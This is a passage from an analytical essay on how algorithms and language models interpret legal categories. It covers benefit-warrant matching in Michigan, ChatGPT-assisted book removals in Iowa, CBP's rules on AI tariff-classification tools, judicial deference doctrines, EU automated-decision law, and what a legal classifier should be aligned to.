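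In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a federal appeals case, Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey explained that when the program found a match, it automatically closed the person's file and sent a notice of a "criminal justice disqualification". The notice told the recipient to contact the police. It didn't mention a warrant, and the agency had instructed its staff not to disclose one.

Walter Barry, who had a mental disability and lived with his mother in Detroit, was receiving $186 a month in benefits. His brother had given Walter's name to the police during an arrest about 25 years earlier, so there was a warrant in Walter's name. Barry's mother took him to be fingerprinted and requested a hearing, and in January 2013 an administrative judge ordered the agency to continue his benefits. In May an employee confirmed that the warrant was still in the police database, and Barry's caseworker wrote that "the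 worker had to follow procedure and close the case again". When Barry sued in July, he had not received that month's food assistance.

The state blamed the faulty police record. Daughtrey's court rejected that argument because even an accurate warrant wouldn't have been enough. Federal law required someone to establish that the person was fleeing and that the police were actively looking for them, and the program checked neither. A caseworker who noticed the wrong name could have helped Barry, but only a different rule could help someone who had a real warrant but had never fled.

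The trial judge declared the policy unlawful in January 2015. That September she found that the state still hadn't stopped, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Barry v. Corrigan*. The appeals court upheld her judgment in August 2016. The ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* counts about 20,000 people in the class and estimates that the state owed $60 million in back benefits, though the organisation represented the plaintiffs. Its lawyers negotiated the payments in 2017 and 2018, and the case closed in 2021, eight years after the program started.

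The case also partly supports the defenders of software. Barry's lawyers could attach the program's written specifications to their complaint, and because the program treated everyone the same way, one judgment could cover the whole class. Twenty thousand decisions by caseworkers, each with slightly different reasons, would have been much harder to challenge together.

### Ambiguity collapse

A language model has no formula like Robodebt's to inspect. Lawyers can read its instructions, but the instructions usually repeat the law's words, and the model's reading of those words isn't written down anywhere.

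In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model returns one of them without the discussion and dispute through which people would ordinarily settle the meaning. The definition covers words with separate meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to a person's body, feelings or reputation. It also covers words with one meaning but unclear boundaries, such as "tall", a kind of vagueness close to what Hart called open texture. It excludes words with one clearly correct sense in context. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice causes certain kinds of harm.

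One of their examples is a school district in Mason City, Iowa. In 2023 the state passed a law that barred school libraries from holding books with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". The phrase clearly covers some passages, but many others are uncertain. It is unclear, for instance, how much a novel can say about an offstage rape before it has described a sex act. The state had given no clear guidance, according to District Administration's *How this Iowa district deployed AI to ban 19 books*, and no parent had challenged a book in the district for at least twenty years. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent, told The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, that it wasn't feasible to read every book and that the district was using what it believed was a "defensible process".

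Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I. to Help Determine Which Books* recounts that staff began with a list of commonly challenged books and dropped from it those whose critics objected to something other than sex. Exman entered about 50 titles into ChatGPT, according to *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023). *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why* (Hagy, 2023) reports that the district asked whether each book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act" and removed it if the answer was yes. The district removed nineteen books, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

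The question followed the statute closely but, as Hagy quotes it, left out an important part, the definition of "sex act." The Gazette notes that the law refers to another section of the Iowa Code for that definition. The model had to supply its own, and it had only a title to work from. The procedure also didn't require anyone to find the passage that broke the law.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues overstate the model's role when they write that the district screened its "entire catalogue". ChatGPT was the first to apply the legal phrase to each book it screened, but campaigners elsewhere in the country had already chosen those books by objecting to them. A more explicit book that nobody had complained about was never screened.

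### Displacement, lock-in and uniformity

Gur-Arieh and colleagues list nine kinds of harm, three of which directly concern who interprets a rule. They call the first "displacement of interpretive authority": the power to settle what a word means passes from people who must answer for it in public to those who design and deploy models.

In Mason City this happened only in part. Exman was a named official who explained the method to reporters. After The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported the removal of *Friday Night Lights*, whose author used to work for the paper, the district put the book back. The district kept the formal decision and took the blame for it, but it had given up its own reading of the law. When asked why a particular book fell under the law, it could cite its procedure, but the procedure hadn't produced a reason specific to that book.

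Lock-in happens when an early choice of meaning becomes the default. For example, a researcher might use a model to label posts as "toxic", and others might then treat those labels as the truth. Courts have a similar problem with precedent, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that judges have ways to limit it, such as deciding only the dispute before them or declining a case that isn't ready.

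In customs, lock-in could happen through past declarations, which some classifiers learn from. If the software that most brokers use classifies the contested HDMI cable with coaxial cables, the records will fill up with declarations that do the same. The next classifier will learn from them, and an official checking the usual practice will find one that looks settled. This is plausible, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue for lock-in from examples and don't measure how often it happens.

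Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument about uniformity, which they call monoculture, is weaker. They argue that because a few companies build the models behind many products, those products may all resolve an open term the same way, and the alternatives may go unnoticed. But they also cite an experiment in which separately trained models often disagreed about how to apply the same written principles. Zhang and colleagues' change of model also suggests that models can differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that both outcomes are a concern, because disagreement shows that a rule leaves a real choice, which agreement would hide. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether models are converging.

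Uniformity is much more likely within a single product, as the repeated errors of Lan and colleagues' classifier suggest. Every importer who uses one broker's software may get the same reading of "self-adhesive". Uniformity is a goal of customs law, but it becomes a problem when the common reading comes from a supplier's model, because the supplier can change that reading with an update that no customs authority has to approve.

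### Don't people do this too?

People also choose one reading of an ambiguous rule all the time. Barzilay had to put Kingpin under one heading or the other, and an officer at a port may do the same with dozens of products a day. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ from people in three ways. Models are cheap and always available, so any tendency in how they read applies to a huge number of cases. People are "perhaps" more likely to treat a model's answer as final, and another person's as something to think about. And when an institution settles a meaning, it usually does so through a recognised procedure, with reasons and a named author whom others can challenge.

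Scale matters, but it isn't unique to language models. Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people using only division, and the official notes to the tariff set one reading for much of the world. Language models make this scale possible for rules that nobody could previously turn into a formula. Somebody used to have to read a book to answer "Does this book describe a sex act?", and different librarians would have drawn the line in different places. Some would have been wrong, but a parent or a colleague could have seen that the line was open to change.

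Only experiments can settle the claim that people treat a model's answer as final, because it is a claim about behaviour. The claim also overstates how much thought people give to human advice, since few people who receive a letter from a benefits office reflect on whether it is right.

The argument about procedure compares models with institutions at their best. A judge publishes reasons, but the clerk who files most of the cases doesn't, and Lipsky's officials often had unwritten policies. A model can also work inside an institution that offers appeals. An importer who has the right to protest a code and get a reasoned ruling still has that right when software suggested the code.

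Barry's case supports the part of the argument that remains. A named judge heard his case and decided in his favour, but within four months the agency moved to cut him off again. A caseworker who loses an appeal can learn from it and treat the next claimant differently. The program kept matching names to warrants because the hearing had corrected one file without changing the rule. A language model with fixed instructions has the same defect, and it may be harder to repair. Michigan could change the condition its program tested for, but a developer who rewrites a prompt to correct one reading has to rerun the other cases to see what else changed.

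## Who has the legal authority to say which category applies?

Most of the people who shape a classifier's answer have no legal power to classify anything. In American customs law, that power belongs to importers, licensed brokers, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the courts. Software has no such power of its own, so CBP has had to decide whose work the software's output counts as.

### Six digits or ten

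In HQ H350722, a ruling of January 16, 2026, CBP considered a foreign online platform that had no broker's licence. Importers uploaded their shipping documents, and the platform connected them with outside brokers who filed the entries. Its AI tool suggested tariff codes based on details such as a product's name, material and end use. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that the company could suggest codes of up to six digits without a licence, because CBP regards these as general information unconnected to a particular import. But if it gave eight- or ten-digit codes to customers whose brokers would file through the platform, it was directing both the customers and the brokers in how to prepare the entry. CBP calls that "customs business", which only a licensed broker can do for someone else.

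The statute defines customs business to include classification and the preparation of documents meant for CBP, "whether or not signed or filed by the preparer". A company therefore can't avoid the licence requirement by having a broker submit the documents it prepares. A six-digit classification falls outside the definition because it isn't enough to file an entry.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave that reason in *Customs business and broker rules; HTSUS classification recommendations; disclaimers* (2022), a ruling for Hampton Products, which supplies packaged goods to large retailers. Hampton gave its customers full codes for the goods they were importing, with a warning that the codes were "advisory only". The customers' own compliance teams confirmed the codes. CBP still required a licence, because these were specific codes for specific goods and would probably end up on a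 customs entry. It distinguished a 2017 ruling that allowed an unlicensed company to offer a database of codes for general reference. The company had to meaningfully implement its disclaimer, which left the choice of code for each entry to a licensed broker.

Lawyers and forwarders have described the disclaimer rule differently. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, writes that a meaningful disclaimer may help a tool that offers only general guidance and operates separately from broker services. Green Worldwide Shipping's *CBP Defines Limits of Unlicensed Digital Platforms in Ruling HQ H350722* (2026) states that disclaimers don't change the outcome for ten-digit codes. The two accounts are consistent under the Hampton ruling, because a disclaimer can help a reference work keep that status but can't give the same status to a code supplied for an upcoming shipment.

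U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ruled on the use of software long before language models. *Definition of "Customs Business"; 19 U.S.C. §1641; 19 CFR Part 111* (2009) concerned an unlicensed service bureau that had programmed its software to extract data from Canadian exporters' invoices and create the entry. The American broker only filed the entry. CBP held that the bureau, as the provider of the software, was doing customs business.

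In a later case, Heizwerthy, a licensed broker in Georgia, wanted an offshore company to read shipping documents, choose the data for each entry and type them into its system. Heizwerthy would then audit and correct the data before sending them to CBP. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Use of an Unlicensed Data Entry Company; Customs Business* (2023), the agency still refused, because choosing the data was already part of preparing the entry. It applied the same reasoning in 2026 to the platform's text-recognition tool, which scanned documents and pre-filled entry forms. Diaz and Pirson (2026) quote the agency as saying that "an unlicensed entity cannot decide what data should appear on an entry".

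### Does the line follow the interpretation?

CBP has recognized how much power a first reader has in its treatment of data, but its rule on codes depends on the paperwork involved. Toy Biz's dispute with Customs was about the first four digits of the code, and the model's classification of the phone film as "self-adhesive" was also fixed by the fourth digit. An unlicensed platform may therefore tell an importer that an action figure is a doll, which is a contestable reading of the law, but may not copy the number of action figures from the invoice into the entry form.

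A reasonable defence of this is that a six-digit code binds nobody, and whoever completes it can reject the heading. The remaining digits also involve real choices, as GPT-5's much lower score at ten digits than at six suggests. But a broker who receives a six-digit code for a doll has a reason to look only at the codes that begin with those digits, so if the heading is wrong, every code on that list is wrong too.

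The licence is also required only for acting for others, and it doesn't guarantee that a qualified person reads the tariff. Under eCFR's *PART 111—CUSTOMS BROKERS*, a person must pass an exam to become a broker, but an importer that files only for itself needs no licence. It could build its own classifier and file whatever ten-digit code it produced. A corporation can hold a licence if at least one of its officers is a broker, and it can then use a model to classify its clients' goods. The main problem with the platform in the 2026 ruling was that it had no licence, and a licensed brokerage could offer much the same tool. Diaz and Pirson therefore go too far when they conclude from the ruling that AI can't replace American brokers in their administrative or analytical work.

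CBP's definition may also cover too much. The customs lawyer Robert A. Shapiro points out in Business Law Today's *Customs Business Confusion* that a commercial invoice is also prepared for filing with CBP. Under the agency's recent reading, a company that generates an invoice for a customer might need a broker's licence.

### What a licensed broker has to supervise

A licensed broker has to exercise "responsible supervision and control" over its customs business. The regulation defines this as whatever degree of supervision is necessary to do the business properly. A brokerage must employ enough licensed brokers for the complexity of the work and the skills of its staff, according to the version of the rule on CustomsMobile. The regulation lists thirteen factors that CBP may consider, including staff training, the volume of business, the share of filings rejected and how often a licensed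 broker audits employees' work.

None of the thirteen mentions software, and some apply to it better than others. An audit of a model's codes can work much like an audit of a clerk's. The rejection rate is a poorer guide, because a valid but wrong code won't raise it if nobody at CBP examines the entry. The list also sets no minimum share of entries that a licensed person has to read, so a company like UPS, whose software clears most packages on its own, can't tell from it how large a sample would be enough.

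CBP has addressed AI more directly in a statement that TariffLens' *AI in Customs Brokerage* quotes without a date or a link. According to the statement, a broker "likely is not exercising responsible supervision and control" when "relying solely on AI output for tariff classification", because the broker has failed to verify the classification. TariffLens sells classification software, so the quotation needs some caution, though it is consistent with the regulation.

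The statement leaves open what counts as verification. TariffLens calls verification mandatory, but it recommends that brokers fully automate routine shipments when the AI is at least 95 percent confident, with people doing periodic audits. Under that model, a broker can verify a system without looking at most of the codes it assigns. CBP might accept this for roasted coffee that arrives every month. It is harder to justify for a new product, because the confidence score comes from the system the broker is supposed to check.

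If the code is wrong, the importer has to show that it took reasonable care. CBP told Hampton that its customers couldn't show this merely by relying on Hampton's codes, since Hampton was neither a licensed broker nor another qualified expert. Even advice from a customs consultant isn't automatically a defence, and a model's unreviewed answer presumably shouldn't carry more weight than that advice.

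The financial risk for brokers is growing too. CBP could already fine them up to $30,000 under the statute on broker licences. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026) reports that the agency is revising its guidelines so that it can also pursue brokers under the general penalty statute for false customs declarations. This gives a brokerage a reason to check its software's output, though people may not check it well.

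### What a judge owes to an official reading

An importer who loses a protest can ask a judge to read the tariff afresh, but the process takes time. On January 27, 2026, the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) issued an opinion on NVIDIA circuit boards for mining cryptocurrency that the importer Atlas had brought in more than four years earlier. Atlas agreed with the tariff code Customs had used but argued that the boards also met the definition of an exclusion from an additional duty. That exclusion is a second regulatory category with its own wording.

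By statute, the court presumes that CBP's decision is correct unless the importer proves otherwise. American courts have held that this presumption covers facts, such as what a board is made of, but not the meaning of the tariff's words. The leading case on meaning is *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), in which the Supreme Court decided how much weight a tariff ruling deserves.

Mead imported day planners, ring binders with a calendar and pages for notes and addresses. Customs let them in duty-free for several years, then decided in 1993 that they were bound diaries and charged a 4 percent duty. Mead objected that a planner isn't a diary and that a ring binder isn't bound. The government wanted the court to apply the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

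Justice David Souter, writing for eight of the nine justices, refused to treat the Customs ruling as binding on courts. Customs had issued it without public notice or comment, and it didn't bind other importers. Forty-six customs offices were issuing between 10,000 and 15,000 ruling letters a year. Souter thought it absurd that rulings with the force of law could be "churned out" at that rate.

But Souter said a ruling letter could still earn respect under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a case about whether a meatpacking company owed its firefighters overtime for nights spent waiting for alarms. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that the weight of an official reading depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, and on anything else that gives it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". In 2002, the appeals court looked at the planners again, found the ruling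 unpersuasive, and decided for Mead.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abolished the *Chevron* doctrine. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency. This changed less for tariff rulings than for many other official readings, because *Mead* had already excluded tariff rulings from *Chevron*. Courts can still give them *Skidmore* respect. CBP's reading of "customs business" is in the same position. The agency has kept its broad definition for decades, which counts in its favour, but a judge could still find the six-digit line unconvincing.

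A judge gives no respect to a code suggested by an importer's software. The code has only practical authority, meaning that other people follow it. It still becomes final if CBP leaves the entry alone, whereas a court can reject an official's ruling even if it is carefully reasoned.

### Could a model's reading earn respect?

Suppose a CBP officer asks a model to draft a ruling on a day planner, reads the draft and signs it. The officer has the legal power to issue the ruling, so the signature makes it official. It is less clear whether a judge should give the ruling any weight under *Skidmore*.

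The argument in favour is that *Skidmore* concerns the quality of the reasoning, and good reasoning doesn't get worse because a machine drafted it. Officials already sign letters that their staff wrote, and American courts rarely ask how much of the work an official did personally. A system like Zhang and colleagues' also quotes the legal notes and lists arguments for and against each candidate code, while many human rulings are shorter. If the model finds a legal note that an officer would have missed, the importer gets a better ruling.

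But *Skidmore* respect depends on the official's experience as well as the written argument. Jackson thought officials deserved a hearing because they had experience and informed judgment that courts lacked. An officer who has handled hundreds of binders may know how the trade uses the word "diary". A model's knowledge of binders comes from text, which a judge can also read. If the officer only looked the ruling over quickly and signed it, it reflects little official experience for a court to respect.

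The written reasons may also not reflect how the model reached its answer. The justifications that Yuvraj and Devarakonda used to train ATLAS came from a model that already had the codes, so a fluent explanation of why a planner is a diary is weak evidence that anyone considered the alternative. Changing the model also altered many of the codes in Zhang and colleagues' test. An agency that reversed that many readings without giving a reason would lose much of its claim to respect.

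Customs' own letter to Mead suggests that a draft would need to show the competing meanings of a term and the reason for choosing one. Customs gave two dictionary meanings of "diary", one for a record of past events and one that included books with printed dates for notes, and explained why it preferred the second. The appeals court disagreed, which was easy to do because both meanings were in the letter. A model that returned only the second meaning would have hidden the point in dispute, which is the ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe.

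A judge could reasonably find a model's argument persuasive in the same way as a good brief from a private lawyer. For the officer's choice of category to earn the additional respect owed to an agency, the officer should have examined the goods and the competing readings, and should be able to defend the choice without rerunning the model.

### When is a prompt a rule?

One instruction to a model can settle more cases than a ruling. If CBP told a model to treat every figure with human proportions as a doll, the model would apply that reading to every toy it classified. Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft of a new binding rule and invite comments. They don't have to do this for interpretive rules, which state what the agency thinks the existing law means, or for rules of internal procedure. An agency could argue that its instruction to a model is one or the other.

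The closest precedent comes from Arkansas, where nurses used to assess people with disabilities and decide how many hours of home care Medicaid would pay for. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services kept the assessments but replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm, which sorted people into groups and gave each group a set number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of care, and several sued.

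In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the algorithm on the recipients. The department had given public notice of its new care programme, but the recipients were likely to prove that it hadn't properly announced the change from nurses to an algorithm. That was enough to uphold the order, so the court didn't have to decide whether the care hours were fair. This makes a claim about missing notice easier to win than one that requires experts to analyse a model.

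The case was decided under Arkansas law and at an early stage, so it doesn't bind federal courts. It also involved a formula that plainly changed what people received. A prompt that only repeats the statute looks more like an interpretive rule, even though the model's reading of the statute will determine the result.

Two federal appeals decisions from 1987 help show when an agency must invite public comments before setting a threshold. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*, the Food and Drug Administration had set a limit for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, in corn. The court found that the agency should have invited comments first because it had treated the limit as binding. In *American Hospital Association v. Bowen*, the government had told medical reviewers which kinds of hospital cases to concentrate on. The court regarded most of these instructions as procedural, so the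 government did not have to invite comments on them.

By that reasoning, CBP could keep a risk score secret if the score only selects shipments for an officer to examine. But if a score above 80 automatically changed the code, the threshold would work like the limit for aflatoxin. A threshold is harder to classify when it officially selects files for review but reviewers nearly always accept the model's answer. The agency would call it procedure, and a court would need evidence of what the reviewers do before it could disagree.

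Customs law also requires CBP to publish a notice and invite comments before it revokes a ruling that has been in effect for at least 60 days, or before an interpretive decision changes how it has treated substantially identical imports. But under its regulations, entries it processed without an officer's review don't count as past treatment. So if brokers' software has put HDMI cables under the same code for years and CBP's computer has finalised the entries, the agency hasn't adopted that reading. This limits the legal effect of the lock-in that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fear. It also means importers may get no warning when CBP starts using a model that flags those cables.

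All these duties apply to government agencies. The firm that writes a prompt for a private broker doesn't have to publish it, however many importers depend on the result.

### When a score counts as the decision

European law addresses more directly when a machine's output becomes a decision. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. When a company relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

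An obvious way around Article 22 is to have one firm produce a score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA what had gone into the score, and it explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it hadn't decided anything, because the bank had refused the loan.

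The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer loan application with a low score.

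This test depends on how heavily later readers rely on the first one, while CBP's depends on whether the code is complete enough for an entry, so the two can produce opposite results. If brokers almost always kept a platform's six-digit code and only filled in the rest, CBP would still allow the platform to work without a licence. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, however, the platform would have made the important decision. The European test requires evidence of what people do with the output, which is harder to collect than a count of digits.

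Article 22 of the GDPR would also rarely help an importer. The GDPR protects people and their personal data, so a company can't use it to dispute the code for a container of cables. Someone like Walter Barry, whose benefits depended on a match with his name, would have a much stronger claim if he lived in the EU.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead regulates how a system is built. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. But the article sets no minimum time for a review and no share of outputs that a person must examine.

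Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. They agreed on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

Tariff classification isn't on the list. According to the Act's preamble, systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement tools. The list does include systems that help judges interpret the law and apply it to the facts of a case. An AI system that helped a European judge decide whether a day planner is a diary could therefore fall under Article 14, while one that answered the same question for a customs officer generally wouldn't.

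## What should a classifier of legal text be aligned to?

A developer who knows who may classify a product still has to decide which answer the software should aim for. AI researchers treat this decision as part of alignment, which means deciding how a system should behave and making it behave that way. The obvious goal for a tariff classifier is the correct code, but "correct" could mean the code that fits the ordinary meaning of the words, the purpose of the people who wrote them, the agency's past rulings, the decision a final court would reach, or the wishes of whoever runs the software. These standards normally all lead to the same code for roasted coffee, but they led to different codes for one Ford van.

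### One van, two headings

In 2009 Ford began importing the Transit Connect, a small van, from its factory in Turkey. Tariff heading 8703 sets a duty of 2.5 percent on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", while heading 8704 sets a duty of 25 percent on vehicles for the transport of goods. The U.S. Court of International Trade recounts the origin of the higher rate in *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. Europe had raised its duty on American chicken, and the United States retaliated with a duty on trucks that people still call the "chicken tax".

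Customers ordered these vans as cargo vans, but Ford built them with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. A subcontractor took the seats out after the vans cleared customs but before they left the port, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade. In the legal research service Midpage's summary of the evidence, the seats had foam and seat belts but no headrests, and Ford used a cheaper fabric for them. The seats saved $4,500 in duty on a van worth $20,000.

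In 2012, import specialists in Baltimore asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection headquarters about the vans. Headquarters answered in *HQ H220856* (2013) that they belonged under 8704. Ford sued, and the trade court ruled for Ford in 2017. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for customs cases, reversed that judgment in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). In June 2020, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*.

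Suppose someone had tested a classifier on the van in early 2018, while the appeal was pending.

| Target | Heading for the van in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning of the words | 8703 as the trade court read them, though another reading was possible |
| Drafters' purpose | Probably 8704 |
| Agency's past rulings | 8704 |
| Latest court judgment | 8703 |
| Forecast of the final court's decision | Uncertain (it turned out to be 8704) |
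| Ford's wishes | 8703 |

A classifier that returned 8704 for this van would have been marked correct on a test built from agency rulings and incorrect on one built from the latest judgment, even though the tariff was the same.

The choice of target can also change a score across a whole test. If Zhang and colleagues also counted the answers that their audit found better supported or professionally defensible, their classifier's six-digit score would rise from 64.2 to 92.6 percent. (They report 96.2 percent on a still more generous count, but their own numbers give at most 94.6.)

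### Text and purpose

The ordinary meaning of the words is a strong candidate for the target, because the words are what lawmakers adopted and anyone can read them. But both courts in the Ford case took the words seriously and reached opposite results. The trade court refused to consider what Ford intended to do with the vans, and the appeals court held that this was a mistake, as Justia's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2019) explains. *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case*, a 2019 post on a customs law blog, adds that the appeals judges agreed the van's structure favoured passengers. They ruled against Ford because they read "principally designed for the transport of persons" as itself referring to use.

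An earlier case about a sport utility vehicle supported them. The U.S. government summarised that case in a brief as requiring the purpose of carrying people to outweigh the purpose of carrying goods. Instructing a classifier to "follow the text" wouldn't have settled whether "designed" includes the maker's plans for the seats.

Purpose is hard to apply to the van because two sets of drafters had different aims. The people who wrote the headings apparently wanted to sort vehicles by what they carry, which favours 8704 for a van that will be used to deliver parcels. The people who set the American rate wanted to respond to a European duty on chicken, which gives no obvious reason to tax a Ford from Turkey decades later. Purpose is a better guide when a rule has one recorded aim, but even then it gives the model more room to supply its own view of what the rule is for.

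*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the method of interpretation among the decisions designers have to make. The options include textualism, which follows the plain meaning of the words, and purposivism, which follows the rule's aim. If a developer's instructions don't specify a method, the model will still read "designed" one way or the other.

### Learning from past decisions

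Past rulings are the easiest target to build, because thousands of them are available as training data. Yuvraj and Devarakonda trained ATLAS on 18,254 of them by minimising this quantity:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the product description, and the y's are the successive pieces of the desired answer in the training data, including the agency's code. p is the probability the model gives to each piece. The total falls as the model gives that answer more probability. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the agency classified the product correctly.

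Such a model can repeat errors more consistently than the people who made them. Suppose 70 of 100 similar declarations use one code and 30 use another. A model that fits these records well gives the first code a probability of about 70 percent, but a system that returns only the top answer returns that code every time. This helps if the other 30 declarations are scattered typing mistakes, but does harm if the brokers who filed the 70 copied the same misreading from one another.

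Expert labels can reflect outdated practice too. The 2022 edition of the Harmonized System introduced heading 8524 for flat panel display modules. In Yang and colleagues' test set, a Xiaomi phone's display assembly is still labeled as a telephone part. Zhang and colleagues' system chose the newer heading, which was scored as an error.

The next edition of the Harmonized System takes effect on January 1, 2028. Some codes will no longer exist and others will cover different goods, so a model that learned only the old codes will be out of date. Zhang and colleagues handle changes in wording by building their index once for each version of the tariff and re-indexing the affected chapters, which is much faster than retraining a model.

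But it wouldn't have helped with the Ford van, because on June 7, 2019, the controlling interpretation changed while the text of the headings stayed the same. A system could have quoted the current tariff perfectly and still relied on a judgment that the appeals court had just reversed. To avoid this, a developer also has to track court decisions and revoked rulings, and find the training examples that depended on them. Yuvraj and Devarakonda describe filtering and cleaning their data but don't mention removing revoked rulings.

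Old law can't be deleted either. The 2019 decision concerned vans from the 2012 model year, and an importer may still be arguing about an entry made under an earlier tariff. A classifier therefore needs the date of the entry as well as the product. ATLAS's training questions give the product description without a date. Its test cases come from a random split of the rulings, so the score doesn't measure how well the model handles later changes. Training on rulings up to a certain year and testing on later ones would be a better test of that.

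Kolt and colleagues say one advantage of law as an alignment target is that it updates "automatically" when legislatures and courts act. They also acknowledge that developers would have to keep updating the legal materials and the tests. For a classifier, making those updates is most of the work.

### Predicting the final court

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about its material consequences. For such a person, a legal duty is a prediction of what a court will do to people who break it. Holmes's idea suggests that a classifier should return the code that the last court to hear a dispute would most probably choose.

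*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers this approach for AI systems in general. Its main attraction is that it ties the system to people with recognised authority. A system that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. Prediction would also have reflected the unresolved dispute about the van in early 2018, by giving an answer such as a 60 percent chance of 8704.

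But a bad man would care about what will actually happen, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) leaves most entries alone, so the best forecast for many doubtful low-duty codes is that no court will ever see them. O'Keefe and colleagues rule out some similar shortcuts, such as a system assuming that it could bribe a judge or hide evidence, even if that would change the outcome. They compare the system to a federal judge who has to guess how a state's highest court would read state law, and who may not base the guess on one of that court's judges being easy to bribe.

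A classifier would therefore have to forecast the outcome of a hypothetical case in which somebody sues and the court learns all the relevant facts, including what happens to the seats. This is a better target than Holmes's, but there is little data for it. Few importers go to court, and those who do tend to have a lot of money at stake. The final court also can't use this method, because its judges can't decide a case by predicting their own decision.

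A forecast also lacks the reasons an importer needs for a protest. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that predicting judgments isn't enough because explanations play a crucial role in the legal system. They add that judicial opinions often omit part of the reasoning behind the decision, which limits what a model can learn from them.

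### The operator's interest

A code with a lower duty saves the importer money and reduces what the customs agency collects, and each side can often find a plausible reading that suits it. In December 2021 a lawyer for Hyundai asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to classify the Santa Cruz, which has four doors, five seats and an open cargo area rated for 1,750 pounds. The lawyer suggested 8703, but CBP chose 8704 in *The tariff classification of a new Hyundai motor vehicle* (2022).

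Training data can bias a classifier toward low or high duties even if the prompt doesn't ask for either. Importers are more likely to question a code with a high duty than one with a low duty, so a developer who retrains the model on the codes that customers accept may bias it toward low duties. An agency's model could have the opposite bias. If officers mostly look for underpayment, most corrections in the agency's records will raise the duty, and a model trained on them may favor high duties. Both effects are plausible, but I wouldn't assume a size for either without measuring it.

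This kind of tilt would be hard to find by checking individual codes, because each code could be defensible. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, 13 percent of the products were contested, and a tool that always chose the lower-duty defensible code for them would never give an indefensible answer. A tester could look for the tilt by swapping the duty rates shown beside two headings. Duty rates aren't part of the General Rules of Interpretation, so the swap shouldn't change the code. Keeping the rates out of the classifier's input would be simpler, although the model might have learned them in training.

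O'Keefe and colleagues want AI systems to be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. That doesn't settle a contested tariff classification, because both codes may be lawful. A lawyer can properly argue for the reading that helps a client, since an official or judge also hears the other side, but a tariff code goes on a declaration that an official may never read. An importer's tool could reasonably put the code with the lower duty first if it also showed the competing code and the argument for it, but the importer would still have to take reasonable care in choosing.

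Importers may also change the product itself to get a lower duty, which customs lawyers call tariff engineering. American law has long allowed this. In *Merritt v. Welsh*, an 1880s case about sugar taxed by colour, the Supreme Court said that an importer commits no fraud if the goods are truthfully invoiced and open to inspection. Ford's seats show that the limits of lawful tariff engineering can be unclear. Ford really did install them, but Customs regarded them as an artifice. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's penalty claims over the vans, without a finding of liability.

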